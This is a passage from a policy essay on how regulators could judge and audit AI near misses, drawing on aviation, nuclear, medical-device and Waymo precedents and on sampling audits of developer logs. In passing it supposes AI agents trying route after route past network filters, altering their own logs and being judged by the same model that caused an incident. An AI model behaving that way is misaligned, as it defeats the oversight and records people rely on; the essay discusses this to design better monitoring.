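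Statistical methods that estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers have the same problem. Forster and colleagues used latent class analysis, which infers the truth from patterns of agreement. The results suggested that the average physician identified 64% of the outcomes that medical care had caused and correctly ruled out medical care for 83% of the rest. At those rates, three physicians who all blame medical care have a better than 95% chance of being right. But this calculation assumes that the physicians make mistakes independently, and it depends on medical care having caused nearly half of the outcomes. If only 5% of the near misses on a committee's list would have caused harm, three equally accurate judges who all predicted harm in a case would be right only about 74% of the time.

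Measuring accuracy requires cases with known outcomes. Dean and Barber included 16 medication errors whose real outcomes were in the medical literature, and used them to check the scores. An AI committee could do the same with events in which a barrier failed. If its readers are well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they rate at 20% should have caused harm. These test cases may differ from true near misses, since barriers don't fail at random. Even so, readers who do badly on them should not make the final decision on near misses.

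### Language models as judges

A language model can read 500 files in an afternoon and costs far less than ten specialists. Researchers have recently tested models on related tasks, with mixed results.

In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a model judged whether incidents in a database involved injuries from autonomous vehicles. Its average kappa with human raters was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between the humans. The researchers tested one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in a single run with only a handful of human raters, and they call the result a sanity check. Deciding whether a report concerns an injury from a vehicle is also much easier than deciding how bad a near miss might have been.

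*MHSafeEval* (2026) comes closer to judging severity. A model scored how harmful a simulated counsellor's replies were in 100 mental health conversations, and two experts independently judged whether each conversation was harmful. The model agreed with the experts in 78% to 87% of cases, which the researchers describe as strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, in the "fair" range.

Agreement with human judges can vary greatly between models and between questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments of chatbot answers to users with signs of psychosis with a consensus of human judges. Overall kappa was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On single criteria, such as whether an answer validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A committee would have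 to test a model on each question it plans to ask, because a model with a good average could still fail on the question that decides whether an event is reportable.

Newer or more complex systems don't always judge severity better. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) tested software that screens safety reports for severity. Scores measured the probability of ranking a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen milder one. On 59 reports, an older statistical method scored 0.85, hospital staff 0.81, and two versions of a language model 0.76 and 0.74. With so few reports, the differences may be due to chance.

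All four studies are about what a text contains or how serious an event was. None tested whether a model can judge what would have happened without a barrier. They also mostly treat human judgement as the correct answer, so a model that copied the doctors' outcome bias would get a high score. Today's models are stronger than some of those tested, but that doesn't remove this problem.

A committee cannot get ten independent opinions by running one model ten times. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but any mistaken assumption from its training will affect all ten. Different developers' models may also share mistakes, because their training data overlap. A model's verdict is also hardly independent if the model comes from the company under review or is the same model that caused the incident, as some of METR's analysis agents were.

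Models have one advantage over human judges: they can rate each version of a case without remembering the others. Caplan and colleagues could not show an anaesthetist both versions of a case, because the first rating would have influenced the second. A committee can give a model the same near miss hundreds of times, changing only the ending, the company's name or the word "successfully", and measure how much the estimate changes. If changing only the company's name moves the estimate across the reporting threshold, the committee shouldn't use that model to judge severity.

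## Having a public authority score the event

Committees and language models can estimate how close an event came to causing harm, but they cannot make a company accept the estimate. In aviation and nuclear power, public bodies have graded near misses on published scales for decades. Four of their arrangements work quite differently from one another.

| Arrangement | Inputs | Scoring rule | Final judge | Main weakness |
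|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Risk Classification Scheme | An organisation's report and its own score | Worst likely accident, plus points for remaining barriers | National authority or EU aviation agency | Assessors may assume that an untested barrier would have worked |
| UK Airprox Board | Radar recordings and accounts from pilots and controllers | Panel discussion, five categories | The board | No explicit probability |
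| US nuclear precursor and significance schemes | Event reports, inspections and a risk model of each plant | Calculated chance of damage to the reactor core | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Heavy dependence on the model |
| US runway-incursion categories | Radar data, reports and closest distance | Four grades of severity, supported by a computer model | Federal Aviation Administration | The agency also employs the air traffic controllers |

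### Points for the barriers that remained

European airlines, airports and air traffic services generally have 72 hours to report a safety event. If they find a risk, they have 30 days for a preliminary analysis and normally three months for a final one. They therefore report the facts before giving a considered judgement.

Rules that the European Commission (2020) adopted for use from January 2021 divide the risk score into two parts. The assessor first picks the type of accident the event was most likely to become, such as a mid-air collision, and estimates how many people it could have killed. The assessor records the result as a letter: X for more than 100 deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for two to 19, I for one, E for lesser injuries or minor damage, and A if an accident was not likely at all.

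The assessor then adds up points for the barriers that stopped the event or still stood between it and the accident:

- the design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure (5 points);
- rules and procedures (3);
- warning systems (3);
- tactical planning (2);
- awareness of the situation and action on it (2);
- late recovery, such as a last-second swerve (1);
- protection for the people involved (1);
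- low energy, meaning that any crash would have been slow (1).

The total, at most 18, is halved and rounded up to give a digit from 0 to 9. A lower digit means less stood in the way of an accident.

Suppose a controller mistakenly clears an airliner to climb through the path of another, and each has 150 people on board. Nobody notices until an onboard system warns the pilots, who follow its instructions and pass safely. A collision could have killed more than 100 people, so the letter is X. The assessor decides that the earlier barriers failed or did not apply. The assessor then gives three points for the warning system and one for the pilots' remaining chance to swerve, and halves the total to get a score of X2. If the controller had noticed the mistake before the warning, that barrier would have added two points, making the score X3. If the warning had also failed and one pilot had swerved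 at the last moment, the score would have been X1.

This method settles several of the choices that make counterfactual questions ambiguous. The assessor doesn't have to decide which single barrier to remove, and backup barriers count even if they did nothing during the event. But assessors may also count a barrier that they merely assume would have worked, which favours an organisation that describes its defences generously. Adding points is also a rough substitute for multiplying probabilities, and it misleads when one fault could disable several barriers. For example, two network filters that use the same list of forbidden websites would earn points twice, even though they are effectively one defence.

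A recital to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) explains that national authorities or the EU aviation agency review the organisation's classification in each report. Under Article 3, they can amend it before they endorse it. An airline may keep using its own risk scale, because an annex sets out how to convert the results. California's emergency office, by contrast, has no stated procedure for changing an AI developer's classification.

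A review is only useful if officials sometimes disagree with what they are sent. The simplest check would be to publish how often they change a score, and in which direction. Member states were due to report on their use of the scheme on 31 March 2026 and every five years after that, according to *Regulation 2021/2082 Arrangements for Implementation of ERCS*.

### A panel of pilots and controllers

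The UK Airprox Board relies on discussion among experts. An airprox occurs when a pilot or controller believes that the distance between aircraft, together with their positions and speeds, may have compromised safety. A pilot or controller can therefore report an event on the basis of that belief alone, and the board decides afterwards how close it was.

Its members are civilian and military pilots and controllers. Staff collect accounts from the people involved, along with radar recordings where they exist, and remove names before the board publishes its findings. The board does not assign blame. It handles a few hundred cases in a busy year and puts each in one of five categories:

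| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | There was a serious risk of collision |
| B | Safety was not assured |
| C | There was no risk of collision |
| D | The evidence was too thin or contradictory to decide |
| E | The event met the criteria for a report, but normal safety standards applied |

In a category A event, chance typically played a major part in preventing a collision. If two aircraft pass 100 feet apart because one pilot saw the other and turned, the board may treat the event as less serious than a pass at the same distance in which neither pilot saw the other. The board is making a counterfactual judgement about how easily the same flights could have ended in a collision. It also assesses how well each barrier worked, so readers can see why two events with similar distances received different grades.

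Category D is worth copying because it prevents a case from being recorded as "no risk" just because evidence is missing. A rise in its share would also show that records are getting worse. Drone reports illustrate the need for it, since a pilot may glimpse a small object for a second or two, radar may show nothing, and nobody may ever trace the operator.

The board doesn't attach probabilities to its categories, so nobody can check whether category A events are, say, ten times as likely to end in a collision as category B events. Annual counts are also hard to interpret, since they rise when pilots become more willing to report.

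### The chance of core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does calculate a probability. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates how close an event at a nuclear plant came to damaging the reactor core. The NRC has a risk model of every plant that maps the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. Analysts enter what happened and calculate:

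chance of core damage = the sum, over every accident sequence that could have followed, of the chance that all the remaining safeguards in that sequence would fail

The programme also covers hidden faults, such as a pump that would not have started. For these, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it existed.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. A storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two diesel generators, either of which is enough, and each has a 3% chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 20% chance that staff can't restore power or cool the core some other way in time. The chance of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.2, or about 1 in 5,600. With one generator already out for repairs, it would be 0.03 × 0.2, or about 1 in 167. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a shared fault, such as bad fuel, disables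 both generators, the risk with both in service roughly doubles, because the shared fault is slightly more likely than both generators failing separately, though much less likely than either one failing.

Analysts mark equipment that failed as failed, but they give equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing. If both generators started during the storm, the calculation still includes the 3%. This avoids the bias that Dillon and Tinsley found in people who judged near misses, in which a good outcome makes the event look safe. It also differs from Pearl's method, in which the analyst uses everything known about the day. The NRC gives up some accuracy about the particular event to better estimate how dangerous the same situation would be next time.

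An event counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, although the threshold can be higher for events that begin with a plant shutdown. It counts as a "significant" precursor if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. The 1-in-a-million threshold is 100,000 times lower than the 10% threshold in the model question about the visa forms, which is reasonable because reactor damage is much worse than an official losing an afternoon. An AI reporting rule could likewise set lower thresholds for worse harms.

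On 10 August 2020, a violent windstorm cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The diesel generators started and supplied the plant for about a day. Storm debris began to clog a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. The plant shut down safely and the core was undamaged, but the NRC also assessed what could have happened. It put the chance of core damage at about 8 in 10,000, just below the level it classes as "significant".

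The accuracy of the result depends on the model. Equipment failures are fairly easy to estimate, because plants test their generators regularly. It is harder to estimate how often tired operators in a storm will think of bypassing a strainer. The total also omits the risk from any sequence that nobody included in the model.

### Contesting the colour of a finding

The precursor programme measures danger whether or not anyone was at fault. The NRC uses similar calculations in its Significance Determination Process to grade failures by the company that runs a plant. If inspectors find that the company fell short of a standard it could reasonably have met, they estimate how much the failure increased the yearly chance of core damage and grade the finding by colour.

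| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

A worse colour generally brings more inspections. The storm at Duane Arnold would not produce a finding by itself, because the weather isn't the operator's failure. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals often need opposite designs. The NRC deals with this partly by running two processes that share data and models, so it can call an event dangerous without accusing anyone.

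Inspectors can settle a green finding fairly quickly. For anything more serious, specialists do a detailed analysis, a review panel of NRC staff considers it, and the NRC sends the operator a preliminary verdict with its reasoning. The operator can then request a conference, which is normally open to the public, or reply in writing. If it does neither, it loses the right to appeal. In its response, the operator might argue that a backup pump would have worked or that its staff would have had an extra hour to respond.

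The operator has 30 days after the final verdict to appeal, on limited grounds. It can argue that NRC staff departed from their guidance or failed to justify the result, that they ignored real equipment or procedures it had told them about, or that important new information has emerged. It can't appeal merely because it prefers another estimate. NRC staff also decide the appeal, so it is mainly a check that the agency followed its rules, rather than a review of the rules themselves.

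The operator's arguments can be narrow and expensive. If the first estimate is 1.2 in a million, a slightly more favourable assumption about one pump can turn a white finding green, even though the estimate's uncertainty is far larger than the change. The operator also knows its own plant better than the NRC does, but the NRC has its own model and can check which assumption changed the result. The California DMV had no similar way to check Google's simulated contacts.

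### Grading close calls on runways

A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway or the protected area around it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each one. In category A, those involved narrowly avoided a collision. In category B, there was a significant potential for a collision, and someone may have had to react quickly. In category C, there was ample time or distance to avoid a collision. In category D, there were no immediate safety consequences.

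The grades that experts give such events by hand can diverge over time, so researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center developed a computer model to make grading more consistent. The user picks a scenario, such as a plane landing while a truck crosses the runway, and enters the closest distance between the two. The model also accounts for conditions that would make the outcome less predictable if the event happened again, such as poor visibility, large aircraft or a late evasive manoeuvre. A 500-foot gap in fog can therefore receive a worse grade than the same gap on a clear day.

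The model's designers built it to reproduce the judgement of experienced raters, and they compared its output with the raters' own scores. A close match shows that the model can apply the experts' standards uniformly, but if the experts all underestimate the danger of fog, the model will too. The model is probably most useful as a second opinion. If it gives an event a B and the panel gives it a D, somebody should explain the difference.

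The more serious weakness is that a public authority isn't automatically independent. The FAA runs most American air traffic control, so it sometimes grades events that its own controllers helped to cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no airports or controllers to defend, can investigate serious cases separately.

### What an AI authority would be missing

These schemes depend on knowledge that AI regulators mostly don't have, starting with a list of the ways accidents happen. A mid-air collision or a damaged reactor core can come about in a limited number of ways, and investigators have studied most of them. But an AI agent whose upload is blocked might give up, try another website, email the files or ask a colleague's agent for help. Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as still immature, and expect the harms to be diverse.

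Regulators also know how often equipment fails. A diesel generator may stay in service for decades and is tested repeatedly by its operator, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. Developers could still measure more than they do now, for instance by sending 1,000 test uploads through a network filter every month. But a filter that stops 99.9% of ordinary test uploads may stop far fewer from an agent that tries several routes until one works, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a generator.

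Aviation and nuclear authorities receive records in a familiar form, such as radar tracks, which are broadly comparable from one airport to another. Logs from two AI developers may not be comparable, because one may leave out the tool calls that the other includes.

An AI authority could start with something like the European points system, which needs a ranking of barriers but not exact failure rates. It could record whether each barrier was tested, assumed to work or known to have failed, and give no points for those only assumed to work. Today, a figure like "1 in 1,250" for an AI near miss would look much more precise than the evidence behind it. The authority could calculate probabilities later, for types of event that developers have rerun many times.

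### California's ban on Waymo freeway driving

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, although no injuries had been reported. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the two incidents behind the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

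Waymo had already paused freeway rides across the country once, after its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. It resumed freeway service in late July after software updates and other improvements, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

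The DMV concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur if operations continue until an investigation of the risk is complete. This counterfactual test concerns future harm. The DMV had to judge what might happen over the following weeks if it did nothing, but it didn't have to show that the cars on Route 101 would have hit a worker on 5 November if something had been different.

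Oddly, under the definition, a longer investigation makes a hazard more likely to qualify. If the chance of a severe injury is 1% a week, it is about 4% over a four-week investigation and 23% over six months. The rule doesn't specify which of these would be "substantial".

The evidence for the ban is mainly that the same kind of mistake recurred after Waymo had tried to fix it, in places where people work on foot near traffic. That is a good reason to doubt the fix, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the risk. In its public statement, the DMV didn't say how fast the cars were going, how close they came to anyone, what stopped them or how many closures Waymo's cars had handled correctly. Counting the three cars in one closure as three independent failures could also overstate the evidence, because they probably ran the same software and may reflect a single error.

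Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions", but that doesn't answer the DMV's claim about what might happen next. The company's statement to the Associated Press made this point only about Route 101, not about the police vehicles on Highway 280. Potter adds that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own recall report. In earlier disputes, the company has cited a claimed 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is right, an average over all of Waymo's driving is weak evidence of how safe its cars are in construction zones, which make up a small part of that driving.

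Waymo didn't publicly resist, however. It restricted freeway rides in its other markets too, and said it was working with the DMV to resume them. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The company has two ways to get the decision changed. One, under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, is to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The company must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the announced conditions don't include a pass mark. As with reruns of an AI agent, the failure rate could still be almost 5% even after 60 staged closures without a mistake.

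It could also request a hearing within five days of receiving the order. The DMV then has 21 days to hold one, and the ban stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a hearing officer from its staff presides, so the department that imposed the ban also hears the first challenge to it. If Waymo received the order on 11 November, its deadline to request a hearing was the 16th, the day before the public learned of the ban. Companies can also ask a court to review such decisions, but that is usually slow.

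Before the April 2026 rules, the DMV had no formal power to impose a partial restriction like the freeway ban on Waymo. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had acted against only two companies. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. An official whose only power is to shut a company down has a strong reason to call a near miss harmless. The freeway ban let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, which made it easier for the DMV to act before anyone was hurt.

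The DMV also gets information that AI regulators don't. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The DMV can also act on credible reports from the public, including social media posts, and require the company to identify every similar incident, with video and the software version. AI regulators can't get similar public reports when an agent edits a developer's internal log, because people outside the company can't film it as they can a robotaxi on a freeway.

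### An investigator for AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can recommend changes, but it can't fine anyone or force a company to adopt them. The independent investigations of serious near misses that GovAI calls for would need such a body, or a standing arrangement with private evaluators such as METR.

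Another proposal is to station government evaluators inside AI companies. The NRC has a similar arrangement at each nuclear plant, where resident inspectors walk around freely and see problems before the operator has written a report. An evaluator could watch how the AI company's staff classify events, select cases from the logs and observe reruns on the company's computers. This would help most with near misses, because an investigation agency can't open a case on an event it doesn't know about.

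Qualified reviewers are scarce, and developers can pay them more than a government can. The NTSB handles a similar shortage by letting manufacturers and airlines contribute engineers to an investigation, while its own staff lead the work and write the conclusions. An AI agency could do the same with developers, but it would need to be able to run its own tests. Otherwise the developer's engineers would supply both the evidence and its interpretation.

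Resident evaluators would be cheap by the industry's standards. Placing four at each of ten developers would cost $16 million a year, assuming $400,000 per evaluator including overheads. Computing power for independent reruns could cost much more. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and an AI authority could do the same, as long as the fee didn't depend on its verdicts. Smaller developers could fairly object to paying as much as the largest.

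The NTSB often needs a year or more to finish an investigation, and by then a developer may have replaced the model involved twice. Publishing early findings helps, and the board released basic facts within weeks of the Santa Monica crash. An AI investigator would also need the power, from the first day, to order a company to preserve a model and its logs and keep them available for supervised reruns. METR could not do such reruns with the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

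**Capture.** Regulators who work closely with an industry can come to see problems as it does. One example is the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which already had resident inspectors. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in parts of several reactors and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner layer to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to reduce the cost to the owner. The precursor programme later estimated that the damage had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, well above the threshold for a "significant" precursor.

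The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators should probably switch companies much sooner, perhaps every year or two, since the handful of companies they evaluate are also their most likely future employers. They should also report to someone outside the office that approves or restricts the company's models, so that an official who agreed to a delay doesn't also judge what happened during it.

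## Auditing the events a developer judged harmless

An evaluator stationed inside an AI company can see events that the company never reports, but most officials see only the reports. Suppose a developer files 25 near-miss reports in a year, all honest and complete. A regulator can check every report and still not know whether the developer wrongly dismissed five other events or 500.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, describe reporting systems of this kind as passive monitoring, in which officials wait for information from companies that know more about the risks than they do. They recommend limiting mandatory reports at first to severe, narrowly defined events, because broad or vague duties can produce superficial compliance and poor data. That is sensible, but it leaves many events just below the reporting threshold, and the developer decides which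 events meet it, so an audit has to cover the ones just below. When the GLASSY committee looked for events that doctors had not reported, the ones it found were about as likely to be real as the reported ones.

American medical-device regulation is a useful model because manufacturers must record why they decided not to report an event, and inspectors can read those records.

### The malfunction test

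*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a section of the US federal regulations published online in the eCFR, gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report two kinds of event to the FDA. The first is an event in which a manufacturer's device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The second is a malfunction that "would be likely to cause or contribute to" death or serious injury if it happened again in that device or a similar one. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

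The second test is a near-miss rule. The manufacturer must judge what would be likely to happen if the malfunction recurred, and doesn't have to work out what would have happened this time if a nurse had not stepped in. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), which explains the rule but isn't legally binding, presumes that any malfunction will recur, so a manufacturer can't dismiss one as a freak event. When a nurse disconnects a failing pump in time, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The same applies to a fault that a technician can fix during routine servicing.

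The FDA also reads "likely" broadly. A malfunction counts as likely to cause death or serious injury if the chance that a repeat would do so is "not remote", a much lower threshold than more likely than not. Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it could do so again. That presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury from the malfunction, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance is remote.

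The test still leaves room for judgement. The rule puts no number on "not remote" and doesn't specify which other safeguards the manufacturer should expect to work next time. A manufacturer that assumes an attentive nurse at every bedside can dismiss many events. If lawmakers adopted the test for AI agents, they would have to state whether to assume the network filter is on or off when the agent tries its upload again.

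### The file behind a decision not to report

A medical device manufacturer doesn't have to report a malfunction if someone qualified to make a medical judgement could reasonably conclude that a repeat would not be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA counts physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers as qualified. They can be the manufacturer's own employees, so the first decision about whether to report is no more independent than an AI developer's.

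Under eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records*, a medical device manufacturer must keep a file on each event with "all documentation of your deliberations and decision making processes", whether or not it reported the event. Under the FDA's guidance, the file should also give the name and title of the person who made the decision. The manufacturer must keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and must let FDA staff read, copy and verify it at any reasonable time. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rules and doesn't require AI developers to preserve their incident logs.

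Two other provisions make it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from not knowing. The 30-day reporting period starts when any employee learns of information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. The manufacturer must also report whatever it could find out by analysing or testing the device. Under a similar AI rule, a developer that could have rerun an agent from its logs could not use as an excuse that it didn't know what the reruns would have shown.

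Decision files also let an auditor check many events at once. Suppose a developer dismissed 300 blocked uploads because a second filter would have caught them. The auditor can find out whether that filter was switched on, and if it wasn't, all 300 decisions need to be reviewed again.

FDA inspectors have used these files to search for missed events. FDA's inspection guide *Medical Device Reporting* told them to sample complaints that the manufacturer had not reported, along with records from one other source, such as repair reports or returned goods. If they found a reportable event, they asked the manufacturer why it had not reported it. On 2 February 2026, the FDA retired the inspection technique that included this guide, according to its *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*. Under the replacement, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), inspectors still check in nearly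 every inspection whether the company's procedures effectively identify reportable events.

Under the 2026 programme, FDA staff should consider action if a company with other deficiencies has failed to report one death, or several serious injuries or malfunctions. Inspectors should record a single unreported malfunction, but it is unlikely to lead to a penalty. A manufacturer therefore risks less by failing to report a near miss than by failing to report a death.

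### Late and misfiled reports

Even with these rules, manufacturers send many reports late. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a study led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis. About 197,000 reports (4.5%) took between 31 and 180 days, and another 402,000 (9.1%) took longer. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths, 198,051 injuries and 401,442 malfunctions, so about two thirds concerned malfunctions, the category closest to a near miss.

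Everhart noticed that late reports tend to come in bunches, with a large share arriving in a single month. This may happen when a company re-examines a group of old complaints and decides it should have reported them. If so, the original decisions were wrong in the same way, and an audit of a few files might have revealed the problem much sooner.

Other reports are filed in the wrong category. AHRQ's *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse*, a summary by a federal health agency, describes researchers who used language-processing software to search the FDA's database for misfiled deaths. They estimated that about 17% of the events in which a patient died were in another category, such as injury or malfunction. Becker's Hospital Review's *23% of medical device deaths not labeled as deaths* gives the number of misfiled deaths as 31,552, which implies about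 186,000 deaths in all. The 23% in its headline appears to be the share of flagged reports that did describe a death.

According to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, an FDA spokesperson responded that the word "death" in a report doesn't automatically make the event a death. This is a fair objection to a word search, but the researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 reports. Some of the 31,552 may still be categorized correctly, because a patient may have died of something unrelated to the device.

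Both studies used only reports that were eventually filed. They show that manufacturers often miss deadlines and that many deaths are reported in the wrong category, but not how many events manufacturers never reported.

An enforcement case suggests how long such problems can last. Cyberonics made an implanted nerve stimulator, used mainly to treat epilepsy. According to NBC New York's *I-Team*, the FDA sent the company warning letters in 2001 and 2004, accusing it of failing to investigate and report patient deaths in time. The company said it had fixed all the problems described in the letters. Years later, after journalists asked about particular deaths, it reviewed its reports and found 108 deaths it had filed as injuries or malfunctions. It blamed unintentional human and procedural errors.

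The company noted that these 108 cases were less than 1% of its 34,728 safety reports on the device. But most of those reports were presumably not about deaths, so the percentage is a poor measure of how often the company misfiled a death. That rate would be the 108 cases divided by the total number of deaths. An AI developer could make its errors look equally rare by comparing them with millions of routine blocked requests.

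The FDA can seek civil penalties, injunctions and criminal prosecution over reporting failures. One critic told ICIJ that manufacturers were not being fined, and that the agency had received 11.8 million device reports without adding enough staff to deal with them. A sampling audit suits a regulator in this position because staff need to read only a small part of the log.

### Drawing 150 events from 2,000

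Suppose an AI developer's log for the year contains 2,000 events that it judged harmless. An auditor draws 150 at random, judges each one again and finds that the developer was right every time. The formula for reruns that all end harmlessly also works here. The highest error rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 2.0%

which is about 40 events. The log could therefore contain more missed events than the 25 that the developer reported.

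The auditor should also know in advance how likely the sample is to reveal a problem. If 1% of the log is wrong, or 20 events, the chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^150 = 78%

So more than one audit in five would find nothing. Both figures are calculated as if the draws were independent, which slightly overstates the chance of finding nothing when the sample is a noticeable part of the log.

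| Events checked | Missed events still possible if the auditor finds none | Chance of finding at least one if there are 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 81 | 52% |
| 150 | 40 | 78% |
| 300 | 20 | 95% |

The first row uses a sample size from the FDA's *Sampling Plans*. Its tables are a little more cautious than the formula, and allow for an error rate of up to 5% when an inspector finds no problem in 72 records. For higher-risk products, such as life-supporting devices, inspectors may use a stricter table that requires 107 records for the same limit. Samples of this size are likely to expose a company that gets many decisions wrong, but are too small to show that a company gets very few wrong.

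These calculations assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. Forster and colleagues estimated that the average physician recognised only 64% of the poor outcomes that medical care had caused. An auditor with the same detection rate would have a 62% chance of finding at least one of the 20 missed events, and finding none in the sample would be compatible with about 60 missed events in the log. The physicians also wrongly blamed medical care for 17% of the other outcomes. At that rate, the auditor would flag about 25 harmless events in the sample, so a panel should confirm each finding before anyone accuses the developer of an error.

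An auditor who knows that the developer called every event in the sample harmless may be inclined to agree or to look for objections. The audit staff could mix in 50 events that the developer did report, without telling the auditor which are which. If the auditor calls many of the reported events harmless too, the auditor may be too lenient.

If two readers each spend three hours on every event, a sample of 150 takes 900 hours, a little over half a year's work for one specialist. The auditor should choose the sample after the developer has closed the log, so that nobody can tidy up the selected files in advance.

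If the auditor finds three missed events, the best estimate is that the log contains 40 of them, although anywhere from about 8 to 115 is plausible. Filing three late reports would therefore not be enough. The developer should also re-examine every event it dismissed for the same reasons as those three, and the auditor should then draw a new sample. Cyberonics' assurance that it had solved its problems would have been more convincing if a new sample had supported it.

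### Sampling risky events more heavily

A random sample consists mostly of the most common events, which are usually the least dangerous. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 events involve an agent trying to change something outside the company or alter its own logs, and the other 1,800 are routine refusals. A random sample of 150 would include about 15 of the risky events. If the developer misjudged 5% of the risky events, the auditor would have a 54% chance of seeing at least one of those mistakes. Checking 100 risky events and 50 routine ones instead would raise the chance above 99%.

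The auditor then has to reweight the results. Suppose the sample reveals five missed events among the 100 risky ones and one among the 50 routine ones. That is six out of 150, or 4%, which would suggest 80 missed events in the log. But this is too high, because the auditor deliberately looked where mistakes were likely. Each risky event in the sample represents two in the log, and each routine one represents 36:

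5 × 2 + 1 × 36 = 46

Most of this estimate depends on a single routine event. If the auditor had not drawn it, the estimate would have been 10. Even if the auditor had found no mistakes among the 50 routine events, the routine part of the log could still contain about 105. Sampling one group more heavily is therefore a good way to find dangerous mistakes but a poor way to count all of them. An auditor who needs to do both should also check more routine events, rather than just move effort from one group to the other.

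The auditor should define the risky group using facts in the logs, such as which tools the agent used and what it tried to change, rather than the developer's severity grades. A developer that underestimated an event has probably given it a low grade too.

### Events that never reach the log

The simplest way to defeat an audit is to leave an event out of the log, whether deliberately or because an engineer fixed a problem and told nobody. An auditor can't find that event by sampling the log, so they need records that somebody else made or that the company keeps for another purpose. The FDA's inspectors used repair reports and returned goods. For an AI developer, these records could include customer complaints, a cloud provider's network records and the server logs of websites that its agents visited. METR used a similar check at OpenAI when it traced messages on the agents' shared board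 back to the transcripts.

Comparing the developer's log with outside records also gives a rough estimate of how many events the log is missing. Suppose outside records contain 60 events that should be in the log, but only 45 of them are there. The log then seems to capture 75% of events, so if it contains 2,000, the true total is about 2,670 and about 670 are missing. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. But events that outsiders notice are probably easier for employees to notice too, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

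This kind of comparison already exists for what companies tell investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They had filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100.

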